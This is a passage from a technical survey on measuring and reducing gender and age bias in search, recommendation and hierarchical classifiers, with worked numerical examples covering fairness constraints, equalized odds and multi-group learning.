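Two studies in *Nature* examined a working search engine and its effect on users. For *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) took 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour", from WordNet, the database that also supplied ImageNet's categories. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google Images results for each category, and 6,392 online workers labelled the gender of the faces. The researchers scored each category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), the same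 scale as Δ.

For text, the researchers used word vectors trained on Google News to measure whether each category was closer to words such as "she" or words such as "he". They could do this for 2,986 categories. The image and text scores were correlated (0.5), but the image scores were more extreme for both male-leaning and female-leaning categories. The average score was 0.14 in images and 0.03 in text. For the 685 occupations that they could match to US labour statistics, the average was 0.15 in images, 0.08 in the workforce and zero in text.

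The comparison with text is indirect because a word vector's position doesn't measure the share of men or women. The researchers therefore rescaled the text scores so that the most female category was at −1 and the most male at 1. They report that other ways of rescaling gave the same result. The comparison with the workforce is more direct because both figures are based on counts of people.

In their experiment, which did not use word vectors, 423 people searched Google for 22 occupations each, looking either for images or for text in Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, they rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men. The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than either of the other groups', on a scale with a maximum of 1. This effect is small, but it was larger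 for some occupations. For example, "model" scored −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. On a test of unconscious associations, the image group was significantly more biased than the control group but not significantly more than the text group, and the researchers call these results suggestive.

The follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), added age to the analysis. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos from several platforms, women appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between them in the workforce. The gap was 6.5 years for celebrities on the film site IMDb, where the researchers knew people's true ages.

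In an experiment with 459 people, those who had found and uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than did those who had uploaded a picture of a man. Participants chose their own pictures, so part of this gap may reflect what they already believed. In the control group, people who thought of an occupation as mostly female also estimated its average age to be lower, by about 2.2 years.

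The follow-up's last test resembles the job site more closely. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write and then score nearly 40,000 CVs. The CVs it wrote for women's names described applicants who were 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience than those it wrote for men's names. The model gave older applicants higher scores, and the increase with age was larger for men than for women, although young women scored higher than young men.

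Both studies use "amplify" in a different sense from the one defined here. They compare images with text, images with the workforce, and people's beliefs with and without a search. Neither compares Google's results with all the pictures Google could have returned, or with the data used to train its ranking system. If 60% of the available pictures of bankers showed men and 57% of the results did, the search engine would have reduced the imbalance, even if men were only half of all bankers.

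Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, came closer to comparing a model with its training data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, used to train several versions of CLIP. They used automatic tools to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million people in the pictures. For each of 2,261 social categories from the 2024 *Nature* study, they then calculated women's share of the pictures whose captions mention the category. They compared this share with how much closer the category's name was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP's embeddings.

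The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test pictures, and a straight line explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias. The remaining variation could come from indirect links in the data, amplification, or both. As with the GloVe scores, even a perfect correlation would not rule out amplification, because correlation does not measure scale.

### Choosing a target for the list

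An auditor has to decide what an unbiased result list would contain before calling one biased. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) describe several possible targets, including equal shares, the shares in a wider population and the shares in the collection. The choice of target can reverse the auditor's conclusion. As before, 80 of the job site's 200 men and 20 of its 200 women are engineers. Suppose a search for "engineer" returns eight men and two women, and that women are 15% of engineers nationally. Women's 20% share of the results is then below an equal share, the same as their share of the site's engineers, and above their share of engineers nationally.

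| Target | Women expected in ten results | Verdict on two women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 3 too few |
| Engineers nationally | 1.5 | Slightly more than expected |
| Everyone on the site | 5 | 3 too few |
| Engineers on the site | 2 | Exactly as expected |

Bias@10 for this list is 0.6, because its target is equal shares. Zhao and colleagues' skew would also be high, because it compares the list with everyone in the dataset. But a search for engineers should return engineers, and the list has the same share of women as the dataset's engineers. Only the comparison with engineers tests whether the search has added to the imbalance among the people who fit the query. To measure amplification of the training data, the auditor would need the share of women among engineers in the profiles the model learned from.

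Equal shares make sense when the list is meant to represent the world and many items fit equally well, as with stock photographs of people cooking. For job candidates, the drawback is that equal shares can give individuals unequal chances. If ten places are split equally between 20 women and 80 men, each woman has an average chance of 25% of appearing and each man about 6%. The site might accept this to counter past exclusion, but it should do so openly, because it is a policy about opportunity, not a correction of the model.

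Population shares suit searches that people use to learn what an occupation looks like. Oesterling and colleagues cite earlier research showing that in 2015, women were 10% of the top 100 Google Images results for "CEO" but 28% of American CEOs. The workforce may itself be the product of discrimination, though, and they warn that bias in the reference population will carry over into the results. The shares in the collection have the same weakness. If the site has discouraged female engineers from joining, a list that matches its membership will underrepresent them too.

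Once the site has a target, it can enforce it without changing the embeddings. Oesterling and colleagues let c equal 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, then measure

the largest |average of c in the results − average of c in the target population| over all groups.

For the list above and a target of equal shares, this is |−0.6 − 0| = 0.6. Their algorithm looks for the K items with the highest total similarity that keep the measure below a chosen limit. In tests on three face image collections, it lost less similarity than feature clipping and other methods for the same improvement in representation. The groups can include combinations of gender and ethnicity, which matters because ordinary searches in one collection returned an average of 21.2% Indian men and 2.8% Indian women.

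### Retrieval systems that use a hierarchy

All of these tests used flat systems. No published study seems to have compared social bias in hierarchical and flat retrieval systems, so we can only infer how a hierarchy affects result lists.

Hyperbolic space could affect search results by favouring items near its centre. With standard curvature, two profiles whose coordinates put them 0.9 from the centre, in directions at right angles, are 5.2 apart, but each is only 2.9 from a profile at the centre. In ordinary space these distances would be 1.27 and 0.9, so central profiles have a bigger advantage in hyperbolic space. If vague profiles are placed near the centre and one group writes more of them, that group could appear too often in broad searches.

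Other systems build the hierarchy into the items' names. In generative recommendation, a language model generates the identifier of the item it recommends. *HASTE* (2026) gives each item a sequence of four codes based on its meaning, which the model generates one at a time. If x is what the system knows about the user, the probability of an item is

P(s₀ | x) × P(s₁ | s₀, x) × P(s₂ | s₀, s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₀, s₁, s₂, x).

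A poor choice of first code can exclude a whole branch. Suppose most male engineers' profiles start with code 7 and most female engineers' with code 12, because their embeddings formed separate clusters. The model gives code 7 a probability of 0.6 and code 12 a probability of 0.3. The remaining codes have a combined probability of 0.3 for the top-scoring man and 0.8 for the top-scoring woman, so his total is 0.18 and hers is 0.24. She should rank first, but a system that follows only the most likely first code never reaches her profile. Keeping several partial sequences at each step reduces this risk.

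A fair comparison would change only the hierarchy. For embeddings, researchers could use matched pairs, as for classifiers, with both models in the same kind of space. For item codes, the flat system should also generate its answers, but with a single unstructured identifier for each item. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) notes that such identifiers share little information between related items. The flat system may therefore be less accurate, so researchers would have to report recall alongside bias.

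The flat and hierarchical systems should search the same profiles with the same gender-neutral queries, over several training runs. The queries should include both broad fields such as "engineering" and specific occupations such as "engine designer", because a hierarchy changes distances differently at each level. For each query, researchers would compare women's share of the top ten results with their share of the suitable profiles, and measure what proportion of the suitable men and of the suitable women each system finds. If women are 20% of the suitable profiles, 16% of the flat system's results and 12% of the hierarchical system's, the hierarchy has added 4 percentage points of bias.

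## Adding fairness constraints to a hierarchical classifier

The job site can enforce a target on a result list without changing its embeddings. Similarly, it can adjust a classifier's predictions without changing the trained model. It can also build a fairness constraint into training, which takes more work but can change the representation. Researchers have tested most of these methods on flat models. Only two of the studies below combine a constraint with a hierarchy.

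### Constraints on a whole batch of predictions

*Men Also Like Shopping*, which introduced the first amplification metric, also proposed a remedy called corpus-level constraints. For each activity or object, men's share of the people in the predictions must stay close to their share in the training data:

b* − γ ≤ men predicted / (men predicted + women predicted) ≤ b* + γ.

Here b* is men's share in the training data and γ is a margin, which the study set at 0.05. If men were 80% of the job site's engineers in the training data, they would have to make up between 75% and 85% of the predicted engineers.

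This rule applies to totals, so the model has to choose the labels for the whole test set together. Trying every combination is impossible for thousands of pictures, so the study used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with a penalty for breaking it.

Suppose the model classifies 90 men and 10 women as engineers. The upper limit of 85% on the share of men can be written as 0.15 × men − 0.85 × women ≤ 0. The left side is 0.15 × 90 − 0.85 × 10 = 5, so the predictions exceed the limit. The algorithm multiplies this excess by a step size of 0.1 and adds the result to the multiplier λ, raising it from 0 to 0.5. It then subtracts 0.15λ from every man's engineering score, adds 0.85λ to every woman's, and predicts all the labels again.

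Each man's engineering score falls by 0.075 and each woman's rises by 0.425. A woman moves into engineering if her highest-scoring alternative led by less than 0.425. If the new totals are 88 men and 15 women, the excess is 0.45 and the penalty rises to 0.545. The algorithm continues until the predictions meet every constraint or it has completed 100 rounds. Each round uses the model's ordinary prediction method, one example at a time, so the developer doesn't need to retrain the model.

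Here are the results on the test sets.

| Task | Constraints broken | Average amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (imSitu) | 149 before, 102 after | 0.042 before, 0.025 after | 24.14% before, 24.01% after |
| Objects (COCO) | 38 before, 16 after | 0.040 before, 0.021 after | 45.40% before, 45.38% after |

The constraints removed between 40% and 48% of the measured amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, but many were still violated at the end. The method was least effective for activities and objects with little bias in the training data, probably because it makes the same adjustment to every picture. On the job site, every woman would get the same upward adjustment whether or not her profile mentions an engineering degree. The women whose classification changed would be those closest to the boundary, and some of them would not be engineers.

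A more serious problem for the job site is that the constraint uses the training data as its target. Suppose the site recruits more women, and they make up 40% of the engineers among its new members. The constraint still allows women to be at most 25% of the predicted engineers. Perfect predictions would violate it, so the algorithm would assign some of the female engineers to other occupations to restore the old imbalance. The constraint may also be impossible to meet for rare occupations. If the model predicts only four people in an occupation, replacing one man with a woman changes men's share by 25 points, so there may be no way to stay within a margin of 5 points.

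A follow-up, *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020), applied similar constraints to the model's probabilities. The method finds the probabilities closest to the model's own that meet the constraints, then picks the most likely labels. This almost removed amplification in the probabilities but cut it by only 30.9% in the final labels. Choosing the most likely label can bring the bias back, just as a threshold can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in labels.

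### Adjusting one threshold instead

Wang and Russakovsky later found a much simpler way to reduce the amplification on COCO. They noticed that the 2017 model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the pictures, although only 71.2% showed one. They used a validation set to find the threshold at which the predicted share of men matched the real one, then applied it to the test set. Amplification on the 2017 metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraints, which set limits for each of 66 objects, had reduced it only to 0.021.

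The threshold worked so well because the model was predicting too many men overall, which raised men's share of the people pictured with each of many objects. A developer should therefore check for this kind of overall error before trying a more complex fix.

However, in the 2017 metric, increases for some objects can cancel decreases for others, so an average of 0.001 does not mean that every object was close to its original share. The threshold was also for a gender predictor, which the job site doesn't need. The site's equivalent would be a threshold for each occupation. But matching the total number of predicted nurses to the real number can leave the split between men and women wrong, or make it worse.

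### A mask that follows the taxonomy

D-TTC, the classifier in *Enforcing Consistency and Fairness in Multi-level Hierarchical Classification*, was designed for a hierarchy from the start. It has a separate output for each level of the tree and uses both a mask, meant to keep the levels consistent, and weights, meant to make the predictions fairer.

The mask passes information down the tree by multiplying each child's raw score by its parent's probability, which the model calculates first. Softmax then turns the results into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of these powers.

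In the paper's example, the model classifying a beauty product gives hair care a probability of 0.9 and cosmetics 0.1. The last two columns below show the softmax of the raw scores and of the masked scores.

| Class | Parent | Raw score | Mask | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Hair care | −0.2 | 0.9 | 11% | 18% |
| Shampoo | Hair care | 0.5 | 0.9 | 22% | 34% |
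| Lipsticks | Cosmetics | 1.3 | 0.1 | 49% | 25% |
| Skin care | Cosmetics | 0.3 | 0.1 | 18% | 23% |

The mask changes the top prediction from lipsticks to shampoo, which agrees with the parent. But it also raises the probability of skin care, which it is supposed to suppress. The two cosmetics classes together still have almost half of the total probability, while their parent has only 10%.

This happens because multiplying a score by a small number moves it towards zero, which is higher than any negative score, so the mask can promote a class that it should exclude. Suppose the model gives hair care a probability of 1, so the mask is 1 for hair colour and shampoo and 0 for the two cosmetics classes. The raw scores are −1 for hair colour, −0.5 for shampoo and −3 for each cosmetics class. Without the mask, each cosmetics class has a probability of about 5%. With it, their scores become zero,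 the highest of the four, and each has a probability of 34%, so the model would predict a cosmetics class despite having given that branch a probability of 0.

A developer can avoid this by applying the mask to the probabilities and then rescaling them to add up to 1. In the paper's example, shampoo would then have 55%, hair colour 27%, lipsticks 13% and skin care 5%.

The network trains with the mask in place, so it may learn scores that avoid the worst cases. The paper's results suggest that it does not avoid them all, or that the mask is too weak. A mask that fully excluded the other branches would make the predicted labels consistent across all three levels for every text. Averaged over seven language models, the share of texts with consistent labels rose only from 33% to 36% on Amazon reviews and from 60% to 64% on DBpedia.

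### Weights for each group

The second part of D-TTC changes how much each training example counts. An example that mentions a man or a woman gets the weight

w = 1 / (N + ε),

where N is the number of examples from the same group for which the model currently predicts the same class, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Gender-neutral examples have a weight of 1. If the model predicts hair care for 30 reviews labelled female, each has a weight of about 0.03. Their combined weight is then about 1, and so is that of the male reviews in the same predicted class, however many there are.

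This balances men against women but makes both count very little compared with the neutral texts. The paper presents the extra attention to neutral examples as an advantage, but a job site would have few of them to learn from, because nearly every profile belongs to someone with a recorded gender.

The formula has another drawback for the job site, because it counts predicted classes instead of true ones. Suppose the model files 60 women and 5 men under nursing, and one of the women and one of the men are really engineers. The woman's profile gets a weight of 1/60 and the man's gets 1/5. Training therefore gives the man's error twelve times as much weight, although the woman's error is the one that follows the stereotype and adds to amplification. If the formula counted true classes, each weight would depend on the number of engineers of that gender, so the woman's would normally be higher.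 The paper does not test this alternative.

### What the mask and the weights did separately

The researchers trained four versions of the classifier on features from each of the seven language models. The table shows their average results. The equalized-odds gap measures how much error rates differ between the groups, and an exact match means the labels at all three levels were correct.

| Dataset | Version | Average equalized-odds gap | Models with a smaller gap than the flat version | Exact match |
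|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Flat | 0.082 | | 15.1% |
| Amazon | Weights only | 0.073 | 6 of 7 | 13.7% |
| Amazon | Mask only | 0.090 | 2 of 7 | 15.1% |
| Amazon | Mask and weights | 0.080 | 5 of 7 | 15.5% |
| DBpedia | Flat | 0.068 | | 36.5% |
| DBpedia | Weights only | 0.057 | 7 of 7 | 35.5% |
| DBpedia | Mask only | 0.066 | 6 of 7 | 37.7% |
| DBpedia | Mask and weights | 0.059 | 6 of 7 | 36.4% |

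In the earlier comparison of flat and hierarchical classifiers, the mask alone usually widened the gap on Amazon reviews and narrowed it on DBpedia. The full method narrowed the gap for most models on both datasets, but most of the improvement seems to come from the weights. The weights alone narrowed the gap for six of the seven models on Amazon and all seven on DBpedia, and they had the lowest average gap on both datasets. Across the 14 pairs of model and dataset, however, the weights alone and the full method each had the smaller gap seven times.

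The reason to include the mask is accuracy. The weights alone lowered the exact-match rate on both datasets, and adding the mask reversed most or all of that drop. A developer who has to use the hierarchy anyway could reasonably add the weights, but these results give no reason to add a hierarchy for the sake of fairness.

These results rest on weak measurements. The gender labels are based on keywords, so a woman's review of a present for her husband could count as male. Most Amazon reviews contain no such keyword, and the 10,000 test reviews are spread over 510 classes at the lowest level, so many classes must have had very few gendered reviews or none. Many of the differences are also smaller than 0.01, and the paper gives no intervals for them.

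The equalized-odds gap also can't show whether a model amplifies bias, because it doesn't record the direction of the errors. Wang and Russakovsky use an example with 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. Suppose a model labels all the men correctly. If it wrongly labels 5 of the 10 other women as painting, its false-positive rate is 50% for women and 0% for men. If it instead misses 15 of the 30 women who are painting, its true-positive rate is 50% for women and 100% for men. The equalized-odds gap is 0.5 in both cases, but the errors in the first case widen the difference between women's and men's painting rates from 50 percentage points in the data to 62.5 in the predictions, while those in the second narrow it to 12.5.

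### Hierarchy and fairness as opposite alignments

Tucker and Shah (2022), in *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, built a network that handles hierarchy and fairness through different settings of the same control. The network learns a prototype for each class, a point in the embedding space that represents a typical member. The prototypes for one concept, such as occupation, define a subspace, which is a line for two prototypes and usually a plane for three. To classify a profile, the network projects its embedding onto the subspace and finds the nearest prototype.

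The network can represent several concepts at once, and the angle between their subspaces determines how they affect each other. If the line from "bird" to "dog" runs parallel to the line from "toucan" to "pug", moving an embedding towards "dog" also moves it towards "pug", as it should in a hierarchy. If the line for gender is at right angles to the line for loan approval, moving an embedding towards "female" does not affect the loan decision.

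Tucker and Shah measure this relation with

alignment = the average of cos²(angle) over all pairs of basis directions from the two subspaces.

For two lines, alignment is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. The maximum is lower for subspaces with more dimensions, because a direction in one subspace can't be parallel to several perpendicular directions in the other. The loss includes alignment multiplied by a weight, so a positive weight pushes the subspaces towards being perpendicular and a negative weight makes them more parallel.

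Two concepts at right angles can still be statistically dependent, so the loss has another term that makes the embeddings around each prototype follow the same bell-shaped distribution outside the subspace. On a German credit dataset, the two terms together raised the ratio between the age groups' rates of favourable predictions from 0.64 to 0.70, where 1 would mean equal rates. Accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

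Tucker and Shah's network performed about as well as earlier methods when they used it only for fairness. On census data, it predicted income with 85% accuracy, and a simple classifier could predict sex from its embeddings only 67% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common sex. When they used the network only for hierarchy, on CIFAR100, it identified the specific class of 76% of pictures, compared with 71% for an earlier prototype network.

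Their final experiment added fairness constraints to a hierarchical classifier. Eight volunteers reached towards one of eight holes to place a bolt, and the network had to predict the hole from one second of hand movement. The hierarchy grouped the holes into left and right. The protected attribute was the volunteer's identity, which an unconstrained network could recognise more than 60% of the time. The table gives averages over ten runs.

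| Fairness constraint | Hierarchy | Correct hole | Ratio of prediction rates (1 is equal) | Demographic disparity (0 is equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 81% | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Yes | No | 41% | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The fairness constraint halved accuracy, and the hierarchy recovered about a third of the loss. The last two rows directly compare a flat and a hierarchical model with the same fairness constraint, which is rare in this literature. Adding the hierarchy made the predictions less equal by 0.01 on both measures, which is smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.02. So in this small experiment, the hierarchy added little or no bias once the constraint was in place.

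The researchers did not report results for a network with the hierarchy but without the constraint, so we don't know whether it would have added bias. The experiment also involved only eight people and protected their privacy, so we can learn little from it about occupations and gender, which are linked in much more complicated ways.

### Adding a penalty to the CPCC loss

The prototype network needs its own architecture. A developer who already trains with the CPCC could keep the existing network and add another term to its loss:

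loss = classification loss − α × CPCC + μ × fairness penalty.

Zeng and colleagues treat the CPCC as one optional term in a general loss, so the mathematics allows a fairness penalty to be added as a second term. The difficulty is choosing what that penalty compares.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the whole distribution of predicted probabilities in two groups. They use a function κ(x, y) that is 1 when two predictions are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart. The penalty is

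log(average κ between pairs of men) + log(average κ between pairs of women) − 2 × log(average κ between a man and a woman).

Suppose every man in a batch has a predicted probability of 0.8 of being an engineer and every woman has a probability of 0.2. The first two averages are 1, so their logarithms are zero. With κ = exp[−(x − y)² / (2 × 0.3²)], the third average is e⁻², and the penalty is 4. The penalty falls to 1 if the women's probability rises to 0.5, and to zero if it reaches 0.8.

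Liu and colleagues tested this penalty and four older ones on flat classifiers. In the Adult census data, they measured the gender gaps in the rate of high-income predictions and in true-positive rates.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Gap in prediction rates | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Difference in average predictions | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
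| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

The simplest penalty nearly achieved demographic parity but increased the gap in true-positive rates by 139%. Three of the other four penalties did the same to a lesser extent, and only the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty narrowed both gaps. The same happened with gender in a second income dataset. When the protected attribute was race, all five penalties narrowed both gaps in all three datasets for which the main table gives results. A developer therefore has to measure every kind of unfairness that matters, including those the penalty does not target.

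The weight on the penalty also needs testing. In one set of trials, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gap in prediction rates from 6.7 to 2.8 points. The right weight would probably change after adding the CPCC, because the CPCC cannot exceed 1 while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty has no upper limit.

The method covers yes-or-no predictions and two groups, so it has to be adapted for a tree. The simplest approach is to calculate one penalty for each class at each level. Comparing every pair in a batch of 128 takes about 16,000 calculations, which is manageable. It is harder to find enough people in each class, because a penalty on true-positive rates needs both men and women who actually belong to it. An occupation that accounts for 1% of profiles will have about one member in the batch. The developer could use larger batches or apply the penalty only to the broader classes.

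A penalty on the embeddings themselves may suit the CPCC better. Comparing all men with all women would conflict with the tree, because men and women hold different jobs, so their embeddings should differ. Comparing them within each occupation, such as male nurses with female nurses, avoids this conflict. In the earlier example, 90 female nurses were at 0 on a line and 10 male nurses were at 10, and the CPCC could not detect the split. A within-class penalty would bring the two groups together, and the class centroid could still be placed to fit the tree. If men and women in each occupation had identical distributions of embeddings, any classifier that used only the embeddings would satisfy equalized odds for every occupation.

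No published study seems to have tried this. A good test would train four models on the same data, covering every combination of tree or no tree and penalty or no penalty, each over several random seeds. Comparing the two models without the penalty would show how much bias the hierarchy adds, and the other two would show whether the penalty removes it. Tucker and Shah's bolt experiment included three of these four combinations.

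### The cost of demographic parity

Some constraints cause errors that no algorithm can avoid. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum error under demographic parity. Suppose 60% of the men on a site and 20% of the women are engineers. Under demographic parity, the model labels the same share of each group as engineers. If that share is 30%, at least 30% of the men must have the wrong label, because 60% are engineers and the model labels only 30% as engineers. At least 10% of the women must also have the wrong label, because the model labels 30% as engineers and only 20% are.

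In general, a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its base rate and r. So

men's error + women's error ≥ |0.6 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.4.

The last step holds because the distance from 0.6 to 0.2 can't be more than the distance from 0.6 to r plus the distance from r to 0.2. When r is between 0.2 and 0.6, changing it only moves errors from one group to the other. Moving r outside that range increases the total.

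| Share filed under engineering | Minimum error for men | Minimum error for women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 80% |

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 20% or more. If the model may file men at a rate up to 10 points higher than women, the minimum sum falls to 0.3, since the general rule is

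sum of errors ≥ difference in base rates − difference in prediction rates.

The sum counts both groups equally, but overall accuracy weights each group by its size. If only a tenth of the site's members are women, the most accurate model that satisfies parity files 60% of each group under engineering. It can then classify every man correctly and still be wrong about 40% of the women, with an overall error of only 4%. A developer who checks parity and overall accuracy would see two good results and miss that all the errors fall on women.

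The bound also applies to any classifier that uses only an embedding with no gender information, so it quantifies the performance lost by removing that information completely.

Real models are usually well above the minimum. Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income from census data in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had high incomes. They added an adversary, as in the work on knowledge graphs, and increased its weight.

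| Adversary's weight | Gap in prediction rates | Sum of the two error rates | Difference between the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 11.2 points |

With a weight of 5, the network came close to parity, and its error rose by two points. Increasing the weight to 50 narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 points and added 6.5 points of error. The minimum for the last row is 19.7 − 2.8 = 16.9%, less than half the actual figure, so most of the errors had other causes. The difference between the groups' error rates hardly changed.

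The journal version, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2022), proves that the bound is tight and describes a randomized classifier that is as accurate as parity allows. With more than two groups, there is no simple formula for the minimum error, but a computer can find it efficiently.

### Which constraint suits which aim

If the aim is to stop the model from making existing differences larger, equalized odds is a better choice than demographic parity. Suppose the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) are the same for men and women. The share of each group filed under engineering is TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate), and subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

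gap in predictions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

Since TPR − FPR can't exceed 1, the gap in the predictions can't be larger than the gap in the data. Exact equalized odds therefore rules out amplification for that class, and a perfect classifier can satisfy it. If the rates are only nearly equal across groups, the model can still amplify bias slightly.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, a weaker alternative that requires only equal error rates. Accuracy parity also permits a perfect classifier, but it does not prevent amplification. The job site's amplifying model wrongly added 10 of 200 men and missed 10 of 200 women, so it satisfied accuracy parity exactly.

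Equalized odds also has a drawback for employers. In the site's original figures, 80 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women are engineers. A model with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% for both groups classifies 76 men as engineers, of whom 64 are (84%), and 34 women, of whom 16 are (47%). An employer might conclude that the women on the list are less reliable candidates. Zhao and Gordon cite Chouldechova's proof that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't equalize both the error rates and these percentages when base rates differ, so only better accuracy would solve the problem.

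In a hierarchy, the developer also has to decide which levels the constraint applies to. Demographic parity for every occupation guarantees it for every field, because a field's rate is the sum of its occupations' rates. Equalized odds for every occupation does not guarantee equalized odds for the field. Suppose engineering contains 80 men and 20 women who design engines, and 20 men and 80 women who are sound engineers. The model recognises 90% of the engine designers and 60% of the sound engineers, regardless of gender, and files the rest outside engineering. If it puts nobody in either occupation by mistake, it satisfies equalized odds for both. But it files 84 of the 100 men under engineering and only 66 of the 100 women, creating an 18-point gap in a field that had none. The site would need a constraint on the field as well, or a model that recognises sound engineers better.

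Demographic parity makes more sense when the prediction distributes an opportunity and has no correct answer, such as which members see an advert for a training course. If the course requires a qualification, the site could use conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates only among people who share some relevant characteristic. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) tested this on census data with occupation as the characteristic. Conditional parity promoted the disadvantaged groups better than ordinary parity, which had left women's disadvantage in professional occupations unaddressed. The paper still expresses doubt that it should be the standard, partly because it could favour undeserving candidates. Conditioning on occupation would also be a mistake if the site's own model had assigned the occupations, because women it had wrongly classified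 as technical assistants would be compared only with other technical assistants.

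## Auditing groups that nest inside one another

Most of the tests so far compare broad groups, such as men and women. A model can pass them all and still fail when tested on a smaller group, such as older women. To find such failures, an auditor has to test a hierarchy of demographic groups as well as the hierarchy of occupations.

### How errors cancel

Suppose the job site tests its model on 1,250 people who really are engineers. The table shows how many the model recognises.

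| | Younger | Older | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 620 of 800 (77.5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Women | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Both genders | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 250 (80%) | 1,000 of 1,250 (80%) |

The model recognises only 20 of the 50 older women, whereas its average rate of 80% would give 40. An auditor who compares men with women, and then younger people with older people, won't see this shortfall because the model recognises 80% of each of those four groups. It recognises 20 more younger women than the average rate would give, which offsets the shortfall in the women's total, and 20 more older men, which offsets it in the older people's total.

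Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the extreme example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the face-matching software in the UK's Police National Database. At one threshold, searches for people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match 3.8% of the time for women and 5.5% of the time for Black people, but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An auditor could not have predicted this by adding the effects of gender and ethnicity, because among Asian people the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), although that difference could be due to chance.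 At a stricter threshold, the software made no false matches.

### A standard for every group at once

Multi-group learning requires one predictor to do nearly as well on every listed group as the best simple predictor for that group. "Simple" means belonging to a set that the developer chooses, such as all logistic regressions, which add up weighted features to estimate a probability. For every group g, the predictor f must satisfy

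error of f on g − lowest error of any simple predictor on g ≤ allowance for g.

Suppose the best simple predictor for older women is wrong 15% of the time and the best one for younger men 8% of the time. With an allowance of 2 points for each group, a model with errors of 17% and 10% passes, so the standard does not require equal errors. A model that is wrong 12% of the time for both groups fails, because its error for younger men is 4 points above that of their best simple predictor.

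A single simple predictor often can't meet this standard, because different groups may need different predictors. Training a separate predictor for each of the smallest groups can also fail, because some have too few examples.

### From everyone down to the smallest group

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (Deng and Hsu, 2024) combines the two approaches for groups that nest, meaning that for any two groups, either they share no members or one contains the other. Its algorithm first appeared in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu, 2023), in work on predicting sets of likely labels.

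The algorithm trains one predictor on everyone and another for each group, using only that group's members. It then works down the tree one level at a time. In each group, it compares the predictor inherited from the parent with the group's own, using the group's training examples. The group switches to its own predictor if

error of the inherited predictor − error of its own predictor ≥ margin.

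Otherwise, a group keeps its parent's predictor. To classify a new person, the model uses the predictor of the smallest group that contains them.

This comparison unfairly favors a group's own predictor because it learned from the same examples, and the advantage is greatest for small groups. The margin is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size. In this example, it is 5 points for a group of 2,000.

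| Group | Examples | Error of inherited predictor | Error of own predictor | Improvement | Margin | Predictor used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 18,000 | 14% | 13% | 1 point | 1.7 points | Everyone's |
| Older women | 2,000 | 24% | 15% | 9 points | 5 points | Their own |
| Older women from one ethnic minority | 200 | 20% | 12% | 8 points | 15.8 points | Older women's |

Older women get their own predictor because it would improve their results by 9 points, more than the required 5. The smallest group would gain 8 points, but with only 200 examples, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

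Replacing a predictor never raises a larger group's error on the training data, because it changes only the smaller group's results and makes them more accurate. Older women are a ninth of all women here, so their 9-point improvement lowers the error for all women by one point, to 13%.

To extend the guarantee to new people, Deng and Hsu use the margin

18 × √([2 log(number of groups × number of simple predictors) + log(8/δ)] / examples in the group),

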